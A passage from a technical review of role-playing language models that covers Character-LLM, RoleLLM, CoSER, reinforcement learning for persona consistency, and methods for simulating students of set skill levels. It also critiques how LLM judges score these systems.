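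The same critic produced these scores and selected which replies to correct and which to store. A system that rewrites replies until they pass a critic will score well with that critic. This can explain only a small part of the result, though, because the score had reached 0.890 before the researchers turned the corrector on.

Most of the overall improvement came from the score for matching the character's mood, which rose from 0.57 to 0.98, but the comparison favoured the full system. The ordinary characters had their mood fixed at 5 and no memory of their earlier replies, while the full system gave the model an up-to-date mood that its reply should match. The result shows that a model can express a mood when the prompt states it. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary character the conversation so far, as profile prompting normally does, and let the model infer the character's mood.

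The researchers also had other models grade the replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the characters played by GPT-4o at 0.868 with the full system and 0.485 with the fixed profile. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was simply biased towards its own judgements, but every judge used the same criteria, which are themselves flawed.

Suppose a character has three traits and a reply shows two of them without touching on the third. The identity score is 0.4 times the lowest trait score plus 0.6 times the average:

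L = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55

That is below 0.6, so the reply goes to the corrector even though nothing in it is out of character. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that an introvert need not show introversion in every turn. Yet the full system's identity score averaged 1.0000 for every character and model, which under these rules means showing every trait in practically every reply. A reader might find such a character a caricature.

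Some of the published scores also do not fit the formula, which sets the overall score to the lower of two parts. Lisa's first draft scores 0 on identity but 0.28 overall, when its overall score should be 0. For another character, the fixed profile averages 0.658 on mood and medium-term state but 0.728 overall, which is higher than the formula allows. The actual scoring must have differed from the description.

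R-CHAR also uses a model as a critic to select its training examples, but Qin and colleagues then tested the result on an outside benchmark and with human raters. Qi and colleagues report no human ratings, though people who read the conversations without seeing the mood numbers could judge whether Lisa seems like the same person from day to day and whether she mentions her anxiety too often.

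## Training the character into the model: Character-LLM and RoleLLM

Role-Aware Reasoning and R-CHAR change a model's weights so that it thinks and replies in character. They build on two systems from October 2023. *Character-LLM* trains a separate model for each person, while *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) trains one model to play many characters, each from a short description.

Training large language models to play fully drawn characters began with these two systems. Developers had already trained much smaller models to play people, and Chen and colleagues describe this earlier work in *The Oscars of AI Theater*. A typical training set was Persona-Chat (2018), about 10,000 conversations between people who had each received a few plain facts to stick to, such as having a doctor for a mother. The 2023 systems aimed to portray characters with a history and a recognisable voice,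 such as Beethoven or the pirate Jack Sparrow.

### From an encyclopedia page to a set of memories

Character-LLM's designers reasoned that people get their personalities from what happens to them. They therefore trained each model on scenes from a life instead of a description of it. They chose nine people: Beethoven, Caesar, Cleopatra, Martin Luther King, Newton, Socrates, Spartacus, and Hermione Granger and Lord Voldemort from the *Harry Potter* novels. The procedure for each was as follows:

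1. The researchers take the person's Wikipedia page as the profile and divide it into passages.
2. GPT-3.5 reads a passage and lists 20 scenes that could well have happened, each with a place and a short background.
3. GPT-3.5 expands each scene into a script, which contains what everyone says but only the main character's thoughts.
4. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on the scripts for that one person.

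One passage about Beethoven describes how a teacher dragged him from his bed to the keyboard for late-night lessons. In the resulting script, the teacher tells him to get up and practise, and Beethoven thinks that he needs his sleep and would sometimes like to be a normal child. The researchers call these scripts "experiences", although GPT-3.5 invented most of the detail. Each person has an average of about 1,600 experiences, or 754,000 words.

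The researchers trained the model for ten passes through the scripts. Its predictions of scripts it had not seen got steadily worse, which usually means a model is memorising its examples. The researchers allowed this because it had come with better replies in early trials.

The trained model needs no profile. It receives only a short instruction to act like the character, along with the place and situation. In the notation used for profile prompting,

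r = LLM_c(s | I_c)

where LLM_c is the model trained for character c, and I_c is the short instruction. The profile P has gone from the prompt, and whatever the model kept of it is now in the weights.

The model also learns the format of the scripts. At the end of one interview, the Cleopatra model produced a private thought about not revealing too much of her plans. When the interviewer asked whether she wanted to add something, she said she had to be careful not to reveal too much.

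### Teaching a character what not to know

LLaMA learned about far more than any one person could know, so a character it plays can show knowledge that the character shouldn't have. Character-LLM calls this failure character hallucination. In the paper's example, someone from ancient Rome who is asked how to write Python should be confused rather than start coding. Answering with code would be a failure even if the code were correct, because an ancient Roman wouldn't know Python.

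Character-LLM's remedy is to add fewer than 100 extra scenes for each character, called protective experiences. GPT-3.5 writes scenes in which a stranger tries to trick the character into discussing things from the wrong era or relationships that never existed. The character responds with confusion, or with anger if that suits the person.

The researchers then asked the model playing Beethoven how to write quicksort, a standard sorting method, in Python. A version trained without the protective scenes answered the question, while the version trained with them said it didn't understand and asked for an explanation. According to the paper, this effect carries over to new questions, and the scenes don't harm the rest of the performance. The paper supports both claims with sample answers but doesn't report how often each version refused. ChatGPT, playing Beethoven from a written profile, also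 denied knowing Python, but then compared sorting algorithms to arranging notes.

Protective experiences probably don't remove knowledge. The Character-LLM paper describes the trained characters as "pretending to be unaware". A question unlike the training scenes may still bring the knowledge out. Voldemort correctly said that he had never taken a plane, but when asked for his favourite film, he chose *The Wizard of Oz* because Dorothy's wish to go home reminded him of his own journey. Spartacus, asked about the car he drove yesterday, described a chariot and complained about the cost of keeping it.

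The idea has outlasted this remedy. *RoleBreak* (2024) uses the same example of the Roman and Python to explain to its LLM judge what counts as a hallucination. *CHARM* (2026), a test of characters from several cultures, states explicitly that a model may know the right answer when its character should decline to give one.

### Interviewing the trained characters

To test the nine models, the researchers interviewed them. There were 857 single questions and 450 longer interviews, in which ChatGPT played a curious visitor and asked follow-up questions whenever the character was vague. GPT-3.5 then graded the replies from 1 to 7 on five dimensions:

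- Memorization: whether the character gives correct and detailed facts about its life.
- Values: whether it judges things as the real person would.
- Personality: whether it thinks and speaks like that person.
- Hallucination: whether it avoids knowledge that the person could not have.
- Stability: whether it keeps all this up over a long conversation.

The judge graded one dimension at a time, following written steps. For personality, it listed the traits in the profile and those in the replies, compared the two lists and chose a score.

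Character-LLM compared its trained models with Alpaca and Vicuna, two general assistants built on the same LLaMA 7B model, and with ChatGPT. These three were given a one-paragraph description of the character. The trained models beat Alpaca and Vicuna on every dimension except values, and overall they came close to ChatGPT, a much more powerful model. The researchers suspect that their models did poorly on values because their answers were shorter, which left less room to express the character's values.

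The Character-LLM paper shows its scores only in a chart. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) later retrained Character-LLM on the original data and reported numerical scores in *Neeko*, using seven criteria of their own and GPT-3.5 as the judge. Character-LLM and prompted GPT-3.5 had nearly the same average, 5.62 and 5.59. Both scored above 4.5 on every criterion except stability, where Character-LLM scored 2.99 and GPT-3.5 scored 2.76.

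In the original test, GPT-3.5 wrote the training scenes, helped to write the questions, conducted the long interviews, was one of the models tested (as ChatGPT) and graded the results. It may therefore have given higher scores to replies that resembled its own writing, and it could easily miss a false detail that sounded plausible.

One answer that the paper presents as a success seems to contain such a detail. Asked about his parents, the model trained as Beethoven described a father who beat him for mistakes at the keyboard, a more vivid detail than anything the other models produced. It also said that his mother had helped him during his early years in Vienna by working as a seamstress. But Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna.

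### How RoleLLM makes its training data

Wang and colleagues wanted to give small open models GPT-4's ability to play characters. They collected 916 English and 24 Chinese film and television scripts and chose 100 characters from them, 95 English and five Chinese. GPT-4 helped pick characters whom a reader could recognise from their words alone. The list therefore favours characters with distinctive speech, such as Jack Sparrow and Sheldon Cooper, over those who speak plainly.

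Each character's profile combines dialogue from the script with a description and catchphrases that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked. The researchers turned these profiles into training data in two ways.

The first is RoleGPT, a method of prompting GPT-4. The system prompt contains the character's description and catchphrases. A search program finds the five exchanges in the script that best match the user's question and inserts them as earlier turns in the conversation, so that GPT-4 continues in the same voice. In a comparison on Chinese characters, a GPT-4 judge ranked this version first 63% of the time. A version with the same examples in a single block of text came first 30% of the time, and one without examples came first 9% of the time.

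RoleGPT answered thousands of ordinary requests in character, and training on these answers teaches a model the character's voice. For example, when RoleGPT was playing Hannibal Lecter, the cultured cannibal of *The Silence of the Lambs*, and was asked for the length of a list containing an apple, a banana and a cherry, its answer began "Three, my dear".

The second method, Context-Instruct, teaches facts about the character. GPT-3.5 reads part of a profile and writes questions for the character, with answers. It also rates each question and explains the rating. For instance, a question to Iron Man about why Spider-Man's behaviour made him angry should get a low rating because it doesn't specify the behaviour. So should a question about whether he played professional basketball, because it has nothing to do with his story. The program discards the low-rated questions and then removes any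 that are too similar to others.

The result is RoleBench, a collection of 168,093 examples. Of these, 147,609 are answers to general requests and 20,484 are questions about the characters.

### One model that reads many descriptions

Wang and colleagues used this data to fine-tune LLaMA-7B for the English characters and ChatGLM2-6B for the Chinese ones, and named the results RoleLLaMA and RoleGLM. They call the method role-conditioned instruction tuning. Each training example begins with the character's name, description and catchphrases, followed by a request and the desired reply. Training lowers

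loss = −Σ log p(rₜ | P, s, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Here rₜ is the next word, or piece of a word, in the desired reply, P is the description, s is the request, and p is the probability the model gives to rₜ. The sum covers only the reply, so the model learns to write replies that suit the description rather than to write descriptions.

RoleLLM combines prompting and training. Its training data comes from prompted models, and its tuned model still receives a role description before every reply. A user can therefore switch from Jack Sparrow to another character by changing the description, which is impossible with a Character-LLM model trained only to be Beethoven.

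### What RoleLLaMA learned

The main measure was Rouge-L, which looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If that series has L words, the model's reply has n and the reference answer has m, the usual form is

precision = L / n

recall = L / m

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Three, my dear". The wrong reply "Four, my dear" shares two of its three words with the reference and scores 0.67 on Rouge-L, while the correct reply "There are three items" scores only 0.29. Rouge-L is therefore a better measure of whether two models write alike than of whether either one is correct.

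RoleLLM compares replies with three kinds of reference: RoleGPT's in-character answers for style, plain correct answers for accuracy, and Context-Instruct's answers for facts. The table gives the scores out of 100, first for characters in the training data and then for ten characters left out of it.

| Model | Style | Accuracy | Facts | Style, new characters | Accuracy, new characters | Facts, new characters |
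|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untrained | 12.9 | 12.3 | 25.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | 24.2 | 35.3 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 35.3 | 25.9 |
| RoleLLaMA-7B | 32.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 25.7 |
| RoleGPT | 57.6 | 53.2 | 32.3 | 60.2 | 53.2 | 29.9 |

RoleLLaMA can imitate the style of new characters from only a description and catchphrases, but its score for factual knowledge of them is 25.7, about the same as the untrained model's. This is to be expected, since a short description leaves out most of what happens in a film.

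Two of the comparisons with RoleGPT are uneven, one in its favor and one against it. The style comparison favors RoleGPT because it scores RoleGPT against its own answers. The researchers had RoleGPT answer each request six times, used five of the answers as references and scored the sixth.

RoleLLaMA had an advantage on facts because it had trained on questions similar to those in the test, with answers by the same writer. The researchers took the test questions from those that Context-Instruct had filtered out, many of them because they resembled other questions. In a further test, with new characters and a different selection of questions, adding the Context-Instruct data raised the score for facts from 28.1 to 35.0. The model had not trained on those characters, so some of this gain probably comes from learning how such answers are usually worded.

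RoleLLaMA did better than its style score suggests when judges compared whole replies. GPT-4 preferred it to RoleGPT 55.8% of the time, and human judges did so 52.0% of the time. For new characters, the figures were 64.5% and 56.1%. But GPT-4 was instructed to always treat a more distinctive way of speaking as better, which rewards exaggeration. When asked whether four weights were in order from heaviest to lightest, RoleGPT's Jack Sparrow briefly and correctly answered yes. RoleLLaMA's also answered yes, but rambled about "Pirate scale sequence" and claimed that none of the weights was heavier than another.

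When trained only on the general requests, RoleLLaMA scored 35.7 for style and 21.4 for facts. When trained only on the questions about characters, it scored 25.1 and 28.2. Trained on both, it scored 32.9 for style, slightly lower than with the general requests alone, but its score for facts rose to 38.1.

### Mistakes that come with the data

Both systems learn from text that another model wrote, so they also learn that model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out in *From Persona to Personalization* that the quality of such dialogue depends on the model that produces it.

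In one scene used to train the Hermione model, Voldemort has cornered her and Harry Potter, the boy he has spent years trying to kill. She offers to lead him to a hidden object that he values. Tempted, he lets them both go, with a warning not to lie to him. In the novel, they escape just as he arrives. The scene gives Hermione a false memory and makes Voldemort easy to reason with. GPT-3.5 may have written him this way for the same reason that a model told to be surly becomes helpful.

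Wang and colleagues had experts check samples of RoleBench. Every reply they checked addressed the request, but only 84% reflected the character's style and personality, and 77% also got the character's knowledge right. In one failure, the sarcastic doctor Gregory House calls the user "my dear Watson", which is Sherlock Holmes's phrase.

Some of the replies that passed are also doubtful. Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in *The Big Bang Theory*, hates any change to his routine. Yet in a reply that the reviewers approved on all three counts, he says he copes with unpredictability by "cultivating an openness to new experiences". This sounds more like a helpful assistant than Sheldon, and a model trained on it will learn to sound that way too.

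Training on the characters' real lines would avoid these errors, but a LLaMA model trained directly on the scripts averaged 8.1 across the three measures, compared with 16.9 for the model without that training. The researchers conclude that scripts need cleaning first. The low score may also be partly due to the measures, which compare responses with GPT-4's answers, because real film dialogue seldom resembles those answers.

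### Adding and changing characters

Character-LLM needs more training time and storage for each added character, because each one requires its own full copy of the model. Training one character took about an hour on eight A100s, which are powerful data-centre chips. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training on a single A100, it took 48.55 hours and produced 107.84 GB of models, the size of eight copies at about 13.5 GB each. At that size, a game with 100 characters would need about 1,350 GB.

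RoleLLaMA avoids this by sharing one model, and its training method, called LoRA, also makes the training itself cheaper. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights W and an input x, the output becomes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width and α controls the size of the correction. A table in LLaMA-7B with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 8, as in RoleLLaMA, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Yu and colleagues trained a single LoRA model on all the characters in 1.72 hours, and it took up 13.49 GB.

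Characters that share a model can also interfere with one another. Yu and colleagues warn that training a model on a new character can make it forget earlier ones, so their system gives each character a separate LoRA correction. Wang and colleagues saw a related problem with RoleGLM. Its style score on its five Chinese characters was 50.5 when it was trained only on them, 47.6 when five English characters were added to the training data, and 39.6 when all 95 were added.

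Changing a character that has been trained into a model is harder than editing a written profile. If a scriptwriter decides that the surly shopkeeper has made up with his brother, a developer using a written profile can change one sentence. With Character-LLM, the developer would have to find and replace every scene that mentions the quarrel, then train the model again. RoleLLM's descriptions are easy to edit, but the facts from Context-Instruct are in the weights and may contradict the new description. Neither paper tests the effects of changing a character after training.

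### What goes into the weights and what doesn't

The two systems put different things into the weights, and on one point they pull in opposite directions.

| | Character-LLM | RoleLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | From scenes about one person | From RoleGPT's answers, with a description in the prompt |
| Facts | From scenes based on an encyclopedia page | From question-and-answer pairs; a new character has only the description |
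| Refusals | From protective experiences | Removed from the training data |
| Skill level | Not trained | Not trained |

When cleaning RoleBench, Wang and colleagues deleted replies in which the model declined to answer. This is a sensible way to remove an assistant's refusals, but it also discourages a character from admitting ignorance. A few refusals got through the filter. For example, Stifler, the foul-mouthed teenager in *American Pie*, objects that he is no scientist when asked for the boiling point of water. More often the character answers. Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of a sixteenth-century Chinese novel, explains how hydrogen peroxide destroys the cell walls of bacteria, whereas Character-LLM would have trained him to respond to the question with confusion.

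Neither system was built to hold a calibrated skill level, so neither addresses the competence paradox. In RoleBench, Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, says "Bah! Numbers!" and then correctly sorts five numbers, including negatives. The reviewers approved this answer, and it would score well on the accuracy measure. A pupil like Alice, trained and tested the same way, would complain about mathematics but still answer everything correctly.

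Character-LLM deliberately leaves out skill. The paper says it is acceptable for a model playing a mathematician to struggle with hard problems, as long as it has a mathematician's views and tastes. Its small model would probably fail many of these problems anyway, but how often it failed would depend on its own ability rather than the character's.

If a developer gave Alice protective experiences about rounding up, she would say she had never heard of it, when she is supposed to answer 12.5 bottles with confidence. Training her to make that mistake would require scenes with the consistent errors that Yuan and colleagues ask for, in about the proportion that suits her skill level.

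## How training compares with prompting

Character-LLM and RoleLLM were mostly compared with prompted versions of other models, so their results mix the effect of training with differences between the models. A fairer test would give one model the same information about a character, once through training and once through the prompt. *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees* comes closest, because it also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the records used to build its decision trees.

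### The same records used in five ways

As with the trees, the model could learn only from the first half of each story and had to predict actions in the second half. The table shows the NLI scores for the characters from stories summarised on the fan site Fandom and for the members of the *BanG Dream!* bands.

| How the model used the first half | Fandom stories | Band dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 55.57 | 65.50 |
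| Fine-tuning | 45.68 | 62.86 |
| Eight similar scenes in the prompt | 56.01 | 68.86 |
| Prose profile summarised from the scenes | 56.91 | 72.25 |
| Decision tree | 60.82 | 77.71 |

Fine-tuning did worse than giving the model no information. The tuned model scored 45.68, and a neutral prediction scores 50, so the tuned model contradicted the character's real action more often than it matched it. The paper's text describes fine-tuning as an improvement on the band dialogue, but its table shows a loss for seven of the eight bands.

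The researchers suggest that the model learned the wording of the first half and then repeated similar actions, instead of learning how the character generally behaves. For example, a shopkeeper who boards up his windows before a storm would still be boarding them up in the spring. Scores kept falling when training continued past the first pass through the records, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not count repeated actions.

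This result is too narrow to rule out training in general. Each model was trained on few examples, about 230 for an average Fandom character and 100 for a band member, whereas Character-LLM used about 1,600 scenes per person. The tuned model also had no profile in its prompt, and the researchers tried only one training recipe on one small model. The result still suggests that a developer with a few hundred records of one character should use them outside the model's weights. On the Fandom stories, a tree built from only 64 records beat the fans' written profiles.

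### Training on thousands of characters

*CoSER* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained models on dialogue from 771 well-known books with 17,966 characters. The data includes the setting of each conversation and the characters' actions and private thoughts. In each training example, the model plays one character in one conversation and learns only from that character's lines. Repeating one person's habits would suit few of these characters, so training pushes the model more towards learning how to use a description.

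*RoleLLM* had reported poor results from raw film scripts, which lack most of this extra material. The thoughts seem to matter. Wang (2025), in *CoSER*, a set of slides on the project, reports that they helped both in training and when the finished model wrote its replies. A good prompt was still useful after training. Adding a character's relevant experiences and conversations to the prompt helped, especially for the largest trained model, while adding raw text from the book barely helped.

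The largest model, CoSER 70B, scored 93.47% on a test where the model reads a character's biography and picks the decision the character made in the book. It scored 75.80% on InCharacter, a personality interview. The paper reports that the model matched or beat GPT-4o on these tests and two others. Because the characters come from published fiction, a large model may have memorized some of their decisions.

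*ACTOR* (2026) gives an example of what such training can change. In a scene about the design of a dome, an ordinary Qwen 7B model had the character Tommaso address himself by name, and then both characters described almost the same handshake. The smaller CoSER model's dialogue avoided the repetition and raised a question about the dome's shape, but soon turned to general reassurance. The comparison covers one selected scene, and the two models are built on different base models.

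Even this large collection has little material on minor characters. *OSPD* (2026), a newer training method, reuses the collection but keeps only 8,932 of its characters, dropping those with sparse profiles or fewer than five conversations.

### Learning from replies written without the profile

Ji, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning*, train a model without asking people to label good and bad replies. The model reads the profile and the conversation, asks itself five questions about how the character would respond, answers them, and then replies. It does the same again with the profile left blank. Training makes the first output more likely and the second less likely:

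loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the output written with the profile and y⁻ is the one written without it. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an output, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy assigns to it, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. After each pass through the data, the model generates new pairs and trains on them.

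Without a profile, the model might answer the surly shopkeeper's customer with polite directions, and with one it might say only "Back wall." Training favours the second reply, but nothing checks that this reply is in character. If the model is still too polite when it has the profile, training will reinforce that politeness. Jun and colleagues used a similar contrast for villains, but they applied it while the model was writing and did not change the weights.

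Ji and colleagues tested the method on the 77 characters of CharacterEval, the Chinese benchmark that Peng and Chen also used. In a harder version, they trained on 60 characters and tested on the other 17. They report that automatic judges and human experts both rated their models significantly higher than the ordinary ones. Part of this is evidence for prompting, though, because the researchers did not train GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and gave them only the prompt with the five questions. The small open models could not always follow that prompt, so the researchers first trained them on 1,000 examples written by a GPT model.

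### Rewarding consistency

A developer can also train the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each line that fits the profile. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B for three roles: a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient seeking mental health support.

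Before training, the model could contradict its profile in its first reply. One profile described Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and worked for a brewery there. When asked what had brought him to the area, the model replied as Ethan that he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue.

The researchers scored a conversation as

consistency = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ)

where T is the number of lines the character speaks, P is the profile and rₜ is one line. J is the verdict of a judge model, 1 if the line fits the profile and 0 if it contradicts it. Training raised this score by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. It also did better than fine-tuning on example conversations.

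The same measure was both the reward and the test, which favours the trained model. Human ratings supported the improvement, but they covered only ten conversations. The judge also sees each line by itself. A line such as "That sounds nice" would fit almost any profile, so a model could raise its score by saying less. The untrained Llama was often less consistent than two other small models but wrote more complex conversations, and the researchers suggest a trade-off between richness and stability.

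They also acknowledge that their method may penalize justified change, such as when a patient slowly gets better. The student profiles describe learning preferences, so the results don't show whether the method could keep Alice at a low level of mathematics.

### When the reward is for correct answers

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, with a reward that depends only on the final answer. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, argue that this can make the model worse at playing a role. In their simplified account, the model has several styles of working, and training changes how often it uses each one:

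new share ∝ old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)μ]

Here μ is the chance that a style leads to the right answer, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Suppose a model uses a careful style and a childlike style equally often, and the careful style succeeds 90% of the time and the childlike style 30%. With β at 0.5, the multipliers are 6.75 and 2.92, so the childlike style falls from 50% of replies to 30%, even though the reward does not measure style.

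PerMix changes training only by adding a randomly chosen persona, such as a job or an education level, to the system prompt for each problem. The reward stays the same. The researchers trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same school mathematics problems. The table shows each version's role-play consistency score, out of 5, and its accuracy on a harder mathematics test under the worst and best of 16 new personas.

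| Further training | Role-play consistency | Worst persona | Best persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 28.6% | 46.0% |
| Worked solutions | 2.53 | 30.3% | 37.2% |
| Personas, solutions rewritten in character | 3.31 | 24.8% | 41.2% |
| Reward for correct answers | 3.06 | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| PerMix | 3.41 | 41.0% | 48.6% |

Ordinary reward training lowered consistency slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06, and fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered it much more. PerMix scored 11.4% higher than ordinary reward training and about 7% higher than the model before any of this training.

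PerMix, however, makes a model worse at imitating a weak pupil. The researchers want a model to solve problems equally well under every persona, so they count the rise in accuracy under the worst persona, from 28.6% to 41.0%, as a success. But a model that sounds more like a small child while solving more problems has a larger competence paradox, and a score for role-play consistency can hide it. Solutions rewritten in character left a wider relative accuracy gap between personas. This may be a better starting point for controlling skill, though the researchers did not set a target skill level for any persona.

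### Mixing a strong model with a weak one

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, control skill directly by combining two models. The strong one is an ordinary model. The weak one is smaller, and the researchers fine-tuned it on wrong solutions that GPT-4o had written to contain either a misunderstanding or a faulty step. At each point in an answer, both models score every possible next word, and the program mixes the scores:

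z = (1 − p)z_weak + p·z_strong

With p at 0, the simulated student is the weak model, and with p at 1 it is the strong one.

For 82 − 25, Ida's method gives 63 instead of 57. Suppose these are the only two possible answers, and the strong model gives 57 a score 4 points higher than 63, while the weak model gives 63 a score 2 points higher than 57. If p is the strong model's weight and 1 − p is the weak model's, the combined lead of 57 over 63 is 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2.

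| p | Lead of 57 over 63 | Probability of answering 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% |

In the experiments, the program always chose the word with the highest score, so this student would answer 63 whenever p is below one third and 57 whenever it is above. A student's level depends on how many questions have switched to the right answer, so the method suits stable misconceptions better than careless slips.

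To match a real group of students, the program tries evenly spaced values of p on questions those students have answered and keeps the value that gives the accuracy closest to theirs. Liu and colleagues tested the method by having simulated students of different levels answer mathematics questions from the learning platform Eedi, and used their answers to estimate each question's difficulty. With a 3B strong model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.38 for students prompted with a skill level. On science questions from new subject areas, the prompted students gave better estimates, with a correlation of 0.27 against 0.22.

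PS² was more reliable than prompting, keeping students' scores in order of skill level throughout. With five or seven levels, prompted students at a lower level sometimes outscored those at a higher one. When the prompt controlled skill by listing what the student knew, the students with the shortest lists got the most questions right. The paper also offers a proof that the distance from the strong model grows as p rises, but this must be a mistake, since the distance is zero when p is 1. In any case, being closer to the strong model would not guarantee a higher score on every question, so the evidence for the ordering comes from the experiments.

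The main limitation is that p sets only an overall level, so it cannot produce a pupil who knows early algebra but not fractions, as the SSKG program can. The mistakes also come from GPT-4o rather than from real students. For 12 ÷ (−4), a weak model trained only on misunderstandings ignored the sign and answered 3, while one trained only on faulty steps multiplied and answered 48. The second error looks like a misunderstanding too, and the prompt for misunderstandings mistakenly specifies "the most likely procedural error", so the two kinds of mistake may overlap.

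It is also unclear how much the training on mistakes contributes. When the researchers mixed in an ordinary small model instead of one trained on mistakes, the simulated students' written answers to science questions became more like real students' answers on one measure and less like them on two others.

### Training on one learner's records

*StudentSim* trains a model on the mistakes of real people. It does this in two stages because few learners leave enough records to train a model from scratch. The first stage pools many learners' records to teach the model common mistakes and how to respond to a tutor. The second continues training on one learner's records. For mathematics, the first stage used 23,400 records from 200 students, and the second used 153 from each simulated student. The second stage needed only 73 records per learner for English as a second language, and used 1,000 for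 chess.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared it with prompted models on records it had not seen. One score measures how closely the simulator matches the learner's own answers or pattern of errors. The other measures how often the simulator reaches the correct response after a tutor's guidance. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B, prompted | GPT-5.4, prompted | StudentSim |
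|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the learner, English | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Matching the learner, mathematics | 0.492 | 0.612 | 0.638 |
| Following guidance, English | 0.020 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Following guidance, mathematics | 0.613 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

The first and last columns are the fairest to compare because they use the same base model. In mathematics, training raised the match with the learner by nearly 15 percentage points. The trained model leads GPT-5.4 by less than three points, so in this subject a developer with access to a much stronger model could get most of this gain by prompting.

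The lead over GPT-5.4 was far larger in chess, at 51% to 23%. But Maia2, a chess program trained on human games, predicted 45% of players' moves with no information about each player except their rating. Most of the advantage may therefore come from learning how people in general play, and a smaller part from learning how one person plays.

The guidance score rises when the simulator reaches the correct answer, whether or not the real learner would have. A mathematics student who corrects 92% of mistakes after one explanation is very teachable. Teachers complained that simulated pupils gave up their mistakes too easily, which this score would count as success. The score also doesn't measure whether the simulator resists feedback aimed at the wrong misconception, which Do and colleagues did test.

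The researchers also used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. Chess players found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of its responses, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. However, only the StudentSim tutor received extra rewards for teaching style and for describing the board correctly, which could explain much of the difference. Its training used the simulator from the first stage, so the result does not show any benefit from imitating individual learners.

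### Why scores from different papers do not line up

These methods can't be put in a single ranking because a high score means something different in each paper. In the decision-tree study, it means predicting what a writer made the character do. For Abdulhai and colleagues it means not contradicting a profile, for Oh and colleagues it includes being equally good at mathematics under every persona, and for StudentSim it means giving the same answer as a particular person. The base models also range from 1B to 70B parameters, so a method can score well because its base model was stronger.

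Scores can differ even when two papers use the same test. In CoSER's test, a judge model looks for flaws in a conversation and rates the severity of each from 1 to 5. Jun and colleagues had one model play all the characters in an 18-turn scene. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) has GPT-4o play the other characters in a 30-turn conversation. A longer conversation gives the judge more chances to find flaws, so the test corrects for length. A skilled partner can also keep a weak character on track.

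Testing a model only on conversations from books used in its training would not show whether it can play a new character. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) tests its models on 100 conversations from books used in training and 100 from other books.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Most of these results depend on a model's judgement. Abdulhai and colleagues provide some of the more detailed evidence on how well such judgements match people's. They asked people to rate excerpts for consistency from 1 to 6, counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent, and compared these verdicts with their model judge's. In their tables, the judge agreed with people 80.0% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 72.9% of the time. The paper's text gives lower averages, 76.7% and 69.2%, but the judge still agreed with people more often than they agreed with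 one another.

The researchers conclude that the judge is more reliable than the human raters. That may not follow if they compared the judge with the raters' majority view, as their reference to "human consensus" suggests. Suppose three people and a judge are each right 85% of the time, independently. Any two people will agree in 74.5% of cases, but the judge will agree with the majority of the three in about 81%, because the majority is right more often than one person. A judge no better than an ordinary rater would therefore produce similar figures.

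The judge's agreement with people also varied with the question. They agreed 94.3% of the time on whether a character in casual chat had contradicted itself, and 88% to 90% of the time on whether patient and student characters fitted their profiles. They agreed only 49.6% of the time on a measure based on asking the character about its background during a casual chat.

A language-model judge can give the right overall result while disagreeing with people about individual replies. When the decision-tree study compared trees with fans' profiles in new scenes, GPT-4.1 preferred the tree in 38.0% of cases and the profile in 26.0%, both within two percentage points of the human judges' figures. These totals don't show that GPT-4.1 and the human judges chose the same replies, but they may be enough to compare the two methods if GPT-4.1's errors don't favour one of them.

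That condition is hardest to meet when the judge also supplied the reward, since training teaches the model to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including replies it scores highly by mistake. Wang adds that earlier judges were biased and could not distinguish between strong models. CoSER therefore gives its judge the original scene for reference, but this introduces another bias, because a believable reply can lose points for departing from the book.

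### Choosing a method

The table compares what each method requires of a developer. The third column shows what it takes to add another character once the system exists.

| Method | Data needed | Cost per new character | Ease of editing | Skill control | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile | A description | Almost none | Easy: change a sentence | Weak | Too capable or too helpful |
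| Symbolic schema | Sub-tasks and likely mistakes | Preparation for each subject | Easy: change an entry | Good for listed skills | Reply and schema disagree |
| Rules run as code | A detailed profile or story records | For a tree, about 58 calls to a large model and 40,000 small checks | Easy: change a rule | Little tested | Misses situations without a rule |
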